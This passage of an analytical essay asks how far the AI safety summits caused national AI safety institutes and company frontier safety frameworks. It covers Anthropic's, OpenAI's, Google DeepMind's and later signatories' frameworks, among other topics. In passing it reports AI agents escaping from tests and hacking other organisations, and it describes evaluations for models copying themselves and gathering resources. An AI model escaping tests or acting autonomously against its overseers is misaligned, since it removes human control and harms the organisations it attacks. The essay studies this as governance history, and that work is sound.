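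Without the summits, Mythos would still have worried the German government. The government could have given the job to its cybersecurity agency, the BSI, which already did some of this work. It partly did so, because staff of the BSI and the Federal Network Agency form the institute's core until it has a permanent home. (Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host it.) The Seoul promise and the British example probably made a separate institute more likely, but on the evidence Mythos influenced the timing more than they did.

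### The countries that founded nothing

Attending the Bletchley summit was neither sufficient nor necessary for a country to found an institute. Of the 28 countries that attended, ten had one by late 2026: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The other 18 had apparently founded none. Four of those (Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) could leave some of the work to the EU AI Office, and China had its loosely organised network. That still leaves 13 countries, including Brazil, Israel, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. Malaysia founded an institute without having attended.

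The countries that did act have a good deal in common.

| Countries at Bletchley | Founded an institute by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| G7 members | 6 of 7 |
| All others | 4 of 21 |
| Signed the Seoul statement of intent | 9 of 10 |
| Did not sign it | 1 of 18 |

G7 membership predicts whether a country has an institute far better than attendance at Bletchley does. G7 countries are rich, have researchers to hire, and already cooperate closely with Britain and the United States on security, so they had more use for an institute and could more easily afford one. The G7's own process is unlikely to explain the pattern, because its code did not provide for testing bodies.

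The Seoul figures look even better for the summits, mostly because of which countries signed. Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Canada had already announced institutes when they signed, and Singapore designated its centre the same month, so signing committed these six to little that was new. Only Australia, France, Germany and Italy had yet to act, and three of the four eventually did.

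France took eight months to found its institute, and was about to host a summit when it did. Germany took two years and founded its institute after Mythos. Australia took 18 months, and neither a summit nor Mythos explains its decision, so it may be the best example of the promise having an effect. Yet India, which had not signed, founded its institute ten months before Australia. Italy seems to be the only signatory still without one.

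### The international network

The same statement of intent, which ten countries and the EU signed at Seoul, launched the international network of institutes. CSIS argued that Bletchley had established the idea of an institute and Seoul gave it international scale. The statement is a dated text that governments negotiated for the summit, and most of the national institutes have no comparable evidence linking them to a summit.

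The American government did much of the work afterwards. Its commerce and state departments convened the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a Chinese-led report from the World Internet Conference, describes the United States as having promoted the network. With two departments supporting the idea, Raimondo might have launched the network without the Seoul summit.

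The G7 was one possible venue. All seven of its members were among the ten countries that signed, and the EU takes part in its meetings, so only Australia, Singapore and South Korea would have needed an invitation. The timing was less favourable, because Italy chaired the G7 in 2024 and had no institute to offer as an example. A G7 network could still have formed a year or so later, probably with fewer members. Governments still see the G7 as a natural place for such work. In September 2026, for example, a German government spokesman responded to new warnings about AI by favouring solutions within the G7, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung* (2026).

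The OECD already had a secretariat and experience with common standards. But it would probably have been slow, as it was with the Hiroshima reports, and Singapore is not a member. Its experience was also in collecting reports from companies, but the institutes wanted to run tests together.

Bilateral agreements were already spreading. Britain and the United States signed one in April 2024, and Britain and Canada announced theirs on 20 May, the day before the Seoul summit opened. Linking all eleven participants this way would have taken 55 agreements. The smaller institutes would probably have signed agreements only with Britain and the United States, and had little to do with each other.

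Later cooperation extended to research funding. Britain's institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Australia's institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research among the project's backers. By February 2026 the fund had over £27 million and was supporting 60 projects in eight countries. This cooperation did not need the network, although ministers announced the new money at the New Delhi summit.

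A United Nations body would have looked quite different from the Seoul network, which did not include China, although China had signed the Bletchley Declaration. The World Internet Conference report argues for a global system centred on the UN, which would include China. In September 2026 Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries used the UN General Assembly to call for common standards, ways to verify them and possibly a new international institution. Neither the United States nor China had joined the call, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The signatories were responding partly to recent cases in which AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations, so we can infer little from their call about what the UN might have done in 2024.

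Without the Seoul summit, the most likely result would have been a set of bilateral agreements centred on London and Washington, which the United States might have turned into a small network in 2025. But an American-led network that had not met before Trump took office in January 2025 might never have started. Because the network was launched at Seoul, it held its first meeting two months before he took office.

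The network has continued since the summits turned away from frontier safety. In July 2025 its members ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Kenya also agreed to join, although it had no institute. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain's institute as coordinator. They dropped "safety" from the name, as the British and American governments had already done with their own institutes, but continued to work on evaluations.

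The network still had political support in late 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signed on 9 November by nine governments and nine companies, recognised the network's role in making test methods and results easier to compare between countries. Only four of the ten countries that had signed at Seoul also signed this declaration: Britain, Canada, France and Japan. It listed efforts that had prepared the way for cooperation, including the Hiroshima Process, the companies' promises at Seoul, a G7 meeting in Evian and a session of the UN Security Council, but did not mention Bletchley.

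## The first company frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit opened on 21 May 2024, so the promise that sixteen companies made there cannot have caused them. Preparations for Seoul could still have influenced the last of the three. The Bletchley summit is a more plausible cause, because Sunak had announced it before any of the frameworks came out.

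| Company | Published | Nearest summit | Levels | If a model reaches a level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Bletchley, six weeks later | AI safety levels, from 1 upwards | Pause training or delay release until the safeguards are ready |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Bletchley, over six weeks earlier | Low, medium, high or critical risk in each category | No release above medium, no further development at critical |
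| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Seoul, four days later | "Critical capability levels" in four domains | Apply a mitigation plan that weighs benefits and risks |

### How a framework works

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels, an idea it borrowed from US rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A chess program would be at level 1, and Anthropic put its model Claude 2 at level 2. A level 2 model might give some information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be much more useful than a search engine.

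Level 3 was the first threshold that would have required new safeguards. A model reaches it if access to the model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what people can already do with search engines and textbooks, or if it scores 50% on a set of tasks that measure early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. A model that normally refuses dangerous requests still counts if someone could bring out the dangerous ability for less than 1% of the cost of training the model. Anthropic included this rule because someone who stole the model could probably train the refusals away.

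Anthropic promised to test for warning signs every three months and each time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted upwards for improvements in method. The company aimed to make the tests trigger early, at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would be dangerous. If the danger began at 600 units, for example, the tests should trigger at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic would test the model at 99 units, find nothing, and not test again until 396, which is late but still well short of 600. This safety margin depends on Anthropic having guessed correctly what a model looks like at a sixth of the dangerous level, and the company acknowledged that the design of such tests was still "nascent".

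Before training a level 3 model any further, Anthropic needed security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that a state could steal them only at great expense. Before releasing the model, Anthropic needed to have world-class experts spend dozens of hours on each type of threat, trying to get dangerous help from it. It could release the model only if they failed. If a test showed warning signs before the security was ready, Anthropic would pause training.

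But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its board could change the policy after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, told VentureBeat that a company that both tests and releases its models faces "a temptation to make the tests too easy". He saw board approval of any change as a protection against this. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

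### ARC Evals and three months of drafting

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from outside Anthropic. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center that later became a separate organisation, METR, was developing a general framework for such policies with the researcher Paul Christiano. *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* quotes METR's definition, under which a developer should specify what capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice". In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) told the Bletchley audience that the Alignment Research Center had been the first to suggest these policies.

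In an update for Bletchley, OpenAI (2023) described giving ARC early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. The summit cannot have prompted that test, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before anyone had announced a summit. But a framework combines testing with an advance promise about what to do with the results, and that promise is much harder to date.

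Amodei's speech contains the best clue to when work on the policy began. He said he had spent 10 to 20% of his time on it for three months, writing several drafts from scratch, and that one of his co-founders had spent half of theirs. He did not say when the three months began. If they ended with publication on 19 September, they began around 19 June, 12 days after Sunak announced the summit. The work could have started earlier, but no known draft or message from before June confirms it.

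The known drafting therefore took place when the summit could have influenced it. Like the imaginary August draft in the worked example on Bayes' rule, it provides almost no evidence for or against that influence.

Anthropic's own explanations are ambiguous. In the policy, it credited "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, EU and US alongside ARC Evals. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, part of its reply to British questions before the summit, welcomed Britain's support for such policies, said the company would like every frontier developer to adopt one, and continued, "This motivated the publication" of its own. "This" could refer to Britain's support or to Anthropic's wish that other developers adopt such policies. Even if it refers to Britain's support, Anthropic had some reason to be gracious to a government that was about to host it.

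The publication date is more helpful, because a company writing mainly for the summit would probably have waited until October, when ministers and journalists were paying attention. Anthropic published six weeks before the summit, and the British government asked companies for their policies only that September, when most of the drafting must have been finished. Anthropic therefore more likely chose its timing independently, though the prospect of a summit may have sped up the work by some weeks. Without Bletchley, it would very probably still have published by early 2024, because it had ARC's idea and a chief executive willing to write the drafts himself. Its level 2 measures for releasing models also overlapped heavily with what it had promised the White House in July.

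### What Britain asked for

Donelan, the technology secretary, asked the leading companies in September 2023 to set out their safety policies before the summit. Anthropic answered in a letter dated 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. On 27 October, the UK government released the companies' answers along with its own *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which described nine processes that a good policy might include.

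In July, many of the companies had already promised six of the nine practices, such as red-teaming and protecting model weights. The government added monitoring misuse, auditing training data and, at the top of the list, "responsible capability scaling", which amounts to a safety framework, including preparations to pause. Companies would also tell governments when a model had crossed a threshold. Officials stressed that none of this was mandatory government policy.

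Much of the content came from the industry and the researchers around it. UK officials wrote in the accompanying press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, that several companies were already putting capability scaling into action. Much as Anthropic had done five weeks earlier, the officials' paper suggested setting warning thresholds deliberately low so that a developer would not overshoot the dangerous one. Christiano had also joined the advisory board of Britain's taskforce by September. The first framework, or at least the thinking behind it, probably influenced the summit more than the reverse.

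Within days, a group of 15 researchers had scored the companies against the government's list. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, gave each company zero, one or two points for each of 42 practices. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. The review omitted Inflection, which the government's press release had left off its list of companies. The reviewers judged what the companies had written, which may differ from what they did.

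The totals are also a poor measure of companies' frameworks. Only seven of the 42 practices appear to concern capability scaling, so a company with no framework could have scored up to 83%. The reviewers noted in their comments that only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. OpenAI had promised one, Microsoft only referred to OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind was still preparing its approach to future models.

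So by its deadline, the British request had not produced any new frameworks. It did get OpenAI and Google DeepMind to say publicly that they were working on one, which would have made the work more embarrassing to abandon. The White House commitments had not required this, and the G7's call for risk policies was much vaguer. The request also gave outsiders a common list of topics to assess companies against, so they could do it much faster than if each company had chosen its own.

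### OpenAI after Bletchley

In late October 2023, OpenAI announced a Preparedness team under Aleksander Mądry and a plan for what it then called a Risk-Informed Development Policy. It presented its progress on frontier safety as part of its contributions to the summit, and linked the work to the promises it had made in July. The upcoming summit almost certainly influenced the date of the announcement.

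In its update for the Bletchley summit, OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with Microsoft. Either company needed the board's approval before deploying a model above a certain capability threshold. The first model the board reviewed was GPT-4, so the board presumably existed before anyone planned the summit. It dealt only with deployment, whereas a framework like Anthropic's also covers whether to continue training. Still, it is the best evidence from any of the three companies that a rule based on thresholds came before the summit. OpenAI said it would use what it had learned from the GPT-4 review in designing its framework.

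OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) described a 27-page document under which the company would grade each kind of risk before and after adding safeguards. If OpenAI rated a model's ability to help with cyberattacks as high even with safeguards in place, it could keep developing the model but not deploy it. If the rating stayed at critical, it would have to stop development too.

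No summit explains this date, since Bletchley was over and Seoul was five months away. Events at OpenAI and in Congress may have mattered more. OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman in November, and he had returned within days. Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI unveils AI risk assessment guidelines* recalled reports that board members had criticised him for putting speed ahead of questions about risk. OpenAI had announced the work three weeks before the dismissal, so the crisis cannot have started it, but it gave the company a good reason to finish. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023) presented the company's approach to catastrophic risk at a Senate forum on 6 December.

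The Bletchley summit may have led OpenAI to publish its framework a few months earlier, because the company had told governments it was coming. Without the summit, OpenAI would probably still have published one in the first half of 2024, given its new team and Anthropic's earlier framework.

OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), prepared for the Paris summit, lists the December 2023 framework as progress on the promises the company had made at Bletchley and Seoul. But the framework was already five months old when OpenAI made the Seoul promise. OpenAI was more accurate in May 2024, when it described the Seoul commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken".

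### Google DeepMind before Seoul

Google DeepMind's framework is the most clearly timed for a summit. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced it on Friday 17 May, four days before the Seoul summit opened. The company would identify how a model could cause severe harm in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity or AI research, and the minimum level of ability a model would need to play a part in that harm. It would run "early warning evaluations" often enough to notice a model approaching this level. If one did, the company would strengthen security against theft, restrict deployment, or both.

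Three days later, Lue (2024) wrote for the company in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* that governments and companies needed shared approaches to managing risk, and that Google DeepMind had introduced its framework to contribute to discussions of them. This nearly passes the smoking-gun test for whether the summit affected the framework's timing. According to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), the company also published the next version shortly before a summit, on 4 February 2025, a week before the Paris meeting.

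The first version also looks as if the company finished it to meet a deadline. Dragan and colleagues called it exploratory and did not expect to implement it fully until early 2025. Their announcement included a mitigation plan that should take account of "the overall balance of benefits and risks", but no promise to pause. First versions are often tentative, though, so this is only weak evidence of a deadline.

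Google DeepMind was working on its framework before the Seoul summit. Its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), published seven months earlier, described a team that was already exploring frameworks for frontier models and sketched a fairly detailed design. Staff would assign each model to a risk category before training, then check during training that it was not becoming much more capable than they had predicted. Afterwards, an expert committee could relax the safeguards if the evidence allowed. The summit therefore probably affected the framework's publication date by weeks or months.

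Bletchley's influence on Google DeepMind is harder to estimate. The company described this work in response to a British request, and in 2024 Dragan and colleagues wrote that they were following "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's term. But the October design was too detailed to have been produced in a few weeks, and an internal council had been reviewing the company's models for more than five years. It seems most likely that Britain's request made Google DeepMind describe its plans earlier and perhaps take them more seriously. By the spring of 2024, two competitors had also published frameworks, so going much longer without one would have been awkward.

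### Other reasons to write a framework

Some people at these companies plainly believed in the idea. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it three months of his attention, and a company that wanted only good publicity could have had a policy written with much less effort. He said that his involvement sent "a meaningful signal to employees" about how seriously the leadership took safety, and that several teams had to hire quickly to be ready for level 3. This is evidence that he wanted to reassure employees, though it does not show that they had demanded a policy. ARC Evals could not compel Anthropic to do anything either, but it had designed tests the company wanted to use, so Anthropic took its advice seriously.

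Reputation mattered too. In November 2023 the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2023) observed that the big AI companies had begun competing to be seen as the one that cared most about safety. At Bletchley, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had been the first major company to publish a scaling policy, and said he hoped for a "race to the top". OpenAI said it avoided Anthropic's name for these policies because models can become much more capable without an increase in scale. That reason is technically reasonable, but avoiding the name also kept OpenAI from appearing to follow a competitor. The companies would have competed this way without a summit, although the summit gave them a better audience.

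The companies could also see regulation coming in Washington and Brussels. Amodei told the governments at Bletchley that policies like Anthropic's were a prototype for regulation and should not replace it. He hoped governments would turn the best parts of companies' policies into rules for testing and auditing. This argument served Anthropic's interests even if he was sincere, because a company will find it easier to obey a law modeled on its own policy.

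Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had so many reasons to write their frameworks that all three would probably have done so even if one of those reasons had been absent. This reasoning does not extend to the other companies that Britain had asked. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft faced the same press and legislators in 2023, but published no frameworks until after they had promised them at Seoul.

### The pledge to pause

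All three companies kept their frameworks after the summits turned to other subjects, and by then they no longer needed a summit to keep revising their policies. Google DeepMind (2025) published a third version of its framework in September 2025, five months before the New Delhi summit, and added a new kind of capability level in April 2026, two months after it. OpenAI has written a separate document to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, but it still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

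Anthropic's promise to pause did not last as well, though the company kept it for more than two years and through several revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) both opened by referring to a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had sections on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review, and an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

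According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a summary of the announcement, the company was responding to practical problems and to lessons from two years of using the policy. This explanation is probably at least partly right, because Anthropic had warned in 2023 that meeting the higher levels might require research breakthroughs, whose timing a company cannot plan.

But practical difficulty does not explain why, by 2026, Anthropic had made the pause depend on its lead over competitors, so that a close competitor was a reason to continue. In 2023 the company had taken nearly the opposite position. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it decided not to count other companies' models when judging how much risk its own model added, and wrote that its own model's dangers would not be acceptable just because other companies' models were dangerous too.

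Anthropic could answer that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and nobody would be safer. This is a serious argument, and it deserves some weight from anyone who thinks Anthropic is more careful than its competitors. But a company with investors and customers would want to avoid pausing anyway, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic changed its mind about what was safest or just found that keeping the promise would hurt its business too much. Either way, competition seems to have influenced the change far more than any promise to governments did.

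Simmons and Hopkins' argument about treaties suggested that a public promise might still hold a company to its policy after commercial pressure had grown. This seems true of Anthropic's promise at Seoul to have a framework, which it still publishes, but not of the unconditional pause. Anthropic had told the British government in 2023 that it was adopting its policy "unilaterally", so it could also change the policy on its own. Amodei attended the New Delhi summit in the same month that Anthropic rewrote the policy, and the declaration there contained no concrete commitments that the change could have broken. If the summit had still focused on frontier safety, ministers might at least have asked him about the pledge in public, though they could not have made his competitors pause as well.

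## The frameworks promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had theirs. Seven of the other thirteen appear to have published in time, if an unfinished draft from xAI counts. Six of those seven did so in the last eight days. The other six companies missed the deadline.

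These dates are strong evidence that the promise affected when companies published. It is harder to tell which of them would have published anyway, or whether the documents changed how they built and released models.

### What the companies promised

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists eight promises. The most important is to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. Companies would explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples, and consult their home governments where appropriate. They would also decide in advance what to do if a model reached a threshold, and would not develop or deploy the model at all if they could not bring the risk below it. Other promises concern staff, money and openness, including explaining what part outsiders played in checking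 the company's work.

The signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices, which repeats the White House commitments of July 2023 almost item by item. Thresholds and a rule for stopping were new to a government-backed text of this kind, but ARC Evals and Anthropic had already developed them in 2023. The summit's contribution was to get sixteen companies to accept them with a deadline.

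Companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why, and could withhold details that were dangerous or commercially sensitive. The promises covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so a company with less advanced models might claim it had nothing to assess, although it had still promised to publish a framework.

The two governments appointed no one to judge whether companies had complied. When a reporter asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

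### Who signed and who published

Four more companies joined later: the Chinese developers 01.AI and Minimax, the American coding start-up Magic, and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The UK government's web page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added new names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is the most complete list of frameworks, and seems to be in order of publication. Some companies did not put an exact date on their documents, so a few dates in the table are estimates based on that order or on file names. For example, the web address of G42's framework appears to contain a time stamp for 6 February.

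| Company | Signed | First framework | Distance from 10 February 2025 | Cites the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | 19 September 2023 | 510 days before | No, published before Seoul |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | 18 December 2023 | 420 days before | No, published before Seoul |
| Google | May 2024 | 17 May 2024 | 269 days before | No, published before Seoul |
| Magic | By early 2025 | Apparently by September 2024 | Over four months before | Unconfirmed |
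| Naver (South Korea) | May 2024 | After Magic and before Meta | At least a week before | Unconfirmed |
| Meta | May 2024 | 3 February 2025 | 7 days before | Yes |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | May 2024 | About 6 February 2025 | About 4 days before | Unconfirmed |
| Cohere (Canada) | May 2024 | Between 3 and 10 February 2025 | Up to 7 days before | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | Between 3 and 10 February 2025 | Up to 7 days before | Yes |
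| Amazon | May 2024 | About 9 February 2025 | About a day before | Yes |
| xAI | May 2024 | Draft on 10 February 2025, finished version on 20 August | Same day, then 191 days after | Not in the draft |
| NVIDIA | By early 2025 | By the end of March 2025 | Up to seven weeks after | Unconfirmed |
| IBM | May 2024 | Only a summary of existing practices | | |
| Samsung | May 2024 | Only a framework for AI on its devices | | |
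| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | May 2024 | None by December 2025 | | |
| 01.AI, Minimax | By early 2025 | None by December 2025 | | |
| Companies that never signed | No | None on METR's list | | |

Every company on METR's list of published frameworks had signed the Seoul commitments by the end of 2025. Magic seems to be the only one that wrote a framework after Seoul but before promising to, since it apparently published while the governments' list of signatories still had only the original sixteen names.

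### Testing the dates

At least four companies had frameworks by September 2024, and at least twelve had them by November 2025. Seven of the twelve published theirs in 2025. Better models, imitation of competitors and many other causes could explain such an increase, but most of them would have led companies to publish at different times over many months. If the Seoul promise mattered, companies should have published just before the deadline.

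Nine companies first published after the Seoul promise. Suppose each had been equally likely to publish on any of the 558 days from 21 May 2024 to 30 November 2025. The expected number in any given period of 28 days would then be

9 × 28 / 558 ≈ 0.45.

Six companies published frameworks in the 28 days up to and including 10 February 2025: Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. If the companies had chosen their dates independently, the chance of six or more publishing in that period would have been about one in 850,000.

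The result does not depend much on the choice of period. Eight of the nine companies published their frameworks in the 265 days between the Seoul promise and the opening of the Paris summit. If those eight had been spread evenly, about 0.85 would have fallen in the last 28 days. The result does not depend on the least certain dates either. If G42 and Cohere had both published outside the window, four of the nine would still have fallen inside it, and the chance of four or more is about one in 1,500.

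These probabilities make the evidence look more precise than it is. Competitors watch each other, so once Meta had published, Microsoft and Amazon may have felt more pressure to follow. The six frameworks published in eight days might represent only two or three independent decisions. Nine cases are enough to reject an even spread of dates, but not to estimate how many of the companies would have published without the promise.

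The other possible causes do not explain well why companies published their frameworks in the week before the Paris summit. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January, so domestic pressure on the four American companies was falling. The EU is a better explanation, because its draft code of practice asked developers for a "Safety and Security Framework" containing much the same things, as *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) pointed out in January 2025. That gave companies another reason to work on a framework, but no reason to publish it that week.

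The companies' earlier behaviour also suggests that the Seoul promise led them to publish. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published no frameworks for more than a year after Britain's request in 2023, and then all three did so within about a week. They had more reason to act by 2025, since competitors had published frameworks and models had improved. But those changes were gradual, while the promise was about to fall due that week.

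### The reasons companies gave

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) makes the most explicit connection to Seoul, stating that it "has its genesis in" the promises Microsoft made with fifteen other developers in May 2024. Meta (2025) described its framework as "in line with" those promises. Amazon called its framework consistent with its endorsement of the "Korea Frontier AI Safety Commitments" and linked to them.

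Such statements are good evidence about timing and form, because a company that names a promise in its opening paragraph knew about it and probably checked its draft against it. They are weaker evidence about motive, because a company looks better if it seems to be keeping its word to governments than if it seems to be following a competitor or preparing for a law. But Microsoft made a stronger claim than it needed to when it wrote "genesis". "In line with" would have earned it the same credit, and would also have suited a policy it had planned for other reasons.

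Microsoft already had some safety measures before Seoul. In its response for the Bletchley summit, Microsoft (2023) described several layers of governance, red-teaming and the safety board it ran with OpenAI, and supported a global licensing system for frontier models. But it had no published thresholds of its own until its 2025 framework, which set them for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy and rated risks from low to critical. Under the framework, Microsoft would screen any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and any other model it expected to be at the frontier. If it found a risk it could not reduce enough, it would pause both development and deployment.

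When Amazon signed, it said the commitments "in many ways represent the culmination of a multi-year effort", according to AWSInsider (2024). This supports the view that the summit brought together work already under way. But Amazon had no framework when it signed, and it published one about a day before the deadline.

The form of these frameworks came mostly from outside the summit. Microsoft used the same four ratings that OpenAI had used in 2023, and Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" closely resemble Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels". Amazon also thanked METR for its feedback. Companies that had to produce a framework by February could copy an existing design, and METR was ready to help them. Without those earlier designs, the Seoul promise might have produced much vaguer documents.

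xAI is the odd case. In the draft it released on the opening day of the Paris summit, xAI (2025) did not mention Seoul at all. Some of the thresholds were placeholders. For a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, the limit was "X% (e.g. 65%)". The company expected the policy to apply only to future models "not currently in development", so on the day it appeared, it covered nothing that xAI was selling or building. The draft looks like the work of a company that needed to publish something by 10 February. Its date and unfinished state are better evidence of the deadline's effect than a polite citation would have been.

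xAI also promised an updated version within three months. It missed that deadline too, as the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The finished framework from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August, more than six months after the Paris summit.

### Were the signatories already willing?

The companies that signed at Seoul may have been the ones that already planned to write a framework. That is clearly true of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

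The other thirteen still had to write their frameworks. Almost nine months should have been enough for nearly all of them if they were all willing and able, but six did not manage it. IBM summarized practices it already had, and Samsung's framework covered AI running on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese developer Zhipu had still published nothing by December 2025. Mistral is French, and its deadline was the summit held in France.

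Signing therefore did not reliably indicate that a company intended to act. This weakens the selection explanation, but it also shows that the promise alone was not enough to make a company publish a framework.

The selection explanation could still hold if the thirteen companies were a mixture. Some, such as Microsoft and Amazon, may have always meant to publish, while others signed for the publicity and did nothing. The promise would then have had little effect on either group, and the willing companies would have held back their frameworks until Paris because it offered a good audience. The dates cannot rule this out, because a company that held back a finished framework for the summit and one that rushed to finish in time would both have published in the same week.

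A company that already had a finished framework would presumably have released something polished. Among the late frameworks, Microsoft's detailed document fits that description reasonably well, but xAI's draft does not. The draft is strong evidence that xAI had not been ready, and xAI most likely wrote it because of the promise.

Of the sixteen companies that made the White House commitments, ten had also made the Seoul promise by early 2025, and eight of those ten went on to publish frameworks. The six that never signed at Seoul were Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, and none of them is on METR's list. The difference is large but hard to interpret, because most of these six do not build the most capable general-purpose models and had less reason to sign or to write a framework.

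DeepSeek is a closer match. By January 2025 it had released a model whose reported performance was comparable to that of OpenAI's o1. It had not signed at Seoul, and it does not appear on METR's list of frameworks. The list also omits Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax, which did sign, so signing seems to have made no visible difference among Chinese developers. According to Pistillo, seventeen Chinese developers had made similar promises in China, including to define "realistic safety risk baselines". They may have cared more about that pledge than about one to Britain and South Korea.

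The promise therefore probably had the most effect on companies that had the staff to write a framework and some reason to care what Western governments and journalists thought, but had not yet made writing one a priority. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft fit this description.

### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements each of the twelve frameworks included in December 2025. The elements are capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities, a schedule for testing, accountability, and a process for updates.

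| Company | First published | Elements present | Missing elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Before Seoul | 9 each | None |
| Meta, G42, Microsoft | Just before Paris | 9 each | None |
| Amazon | Just before Paris | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | Between the summits | 7 | Halting deployment, full-ability tests |
| xAI | Just before Paris | 6 | Halting development, full-ability tests, test schedule |
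| Naver | Between the summits | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, full-ability tests |
| NVIDIA | After Paris | 5 | Thresholds, halting deployment, full-ability tests, test schedule |
| Cohere | Just before Paris | 4 | Thresholds, both halting conditions, full-ability tests, test schedule |

The companies that published before Seoul average 9 elements, and the six that published just before Paris average 7.5. The comparison is biased toward the early companies. When METR first drew up its analysis in August 2024, there were few policies to study besides theirs, so frameworks by Anthropic or OpenAI were very unlikely to lack the elements. The early companies had also had more time for revisions. The range among the companies that published just before Paris is more notable. Meta, G42 and Microsoft have every element on the list, while Cohere has less than half.

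Some of the missing elements were things the companies had promised. Thresholds were the core of the Seoul commitments, but by METR's count Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA had none. The commitments also cover both developing and deploying a model. Amazon promised not to deploy a model whose risks it could not control, but set no conditions for halting development. By the end of 2025, only eight of the original sixteen signatories had a framework with thresholds, and three of those had published their frameworks before making the Seoul commitments.

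METR counted only whether an element was present, which is an easy test to pass. Meta has a threshold at which it would stop development, but a model reaches it only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks Meta describes. Suppose a rival's model could already help someone build a biological weapon, and Meta's new model could too. Meta might conclude that its own model did not uniquely enable the attack and so did not reach the threshold. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, criticised the ambiguity of "uniquely" and faulted the framework for covering only misuse, though it also praised Meta for fulfilling its commitments. Meta's security promise for its most dangerous models applies only as far as protection is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

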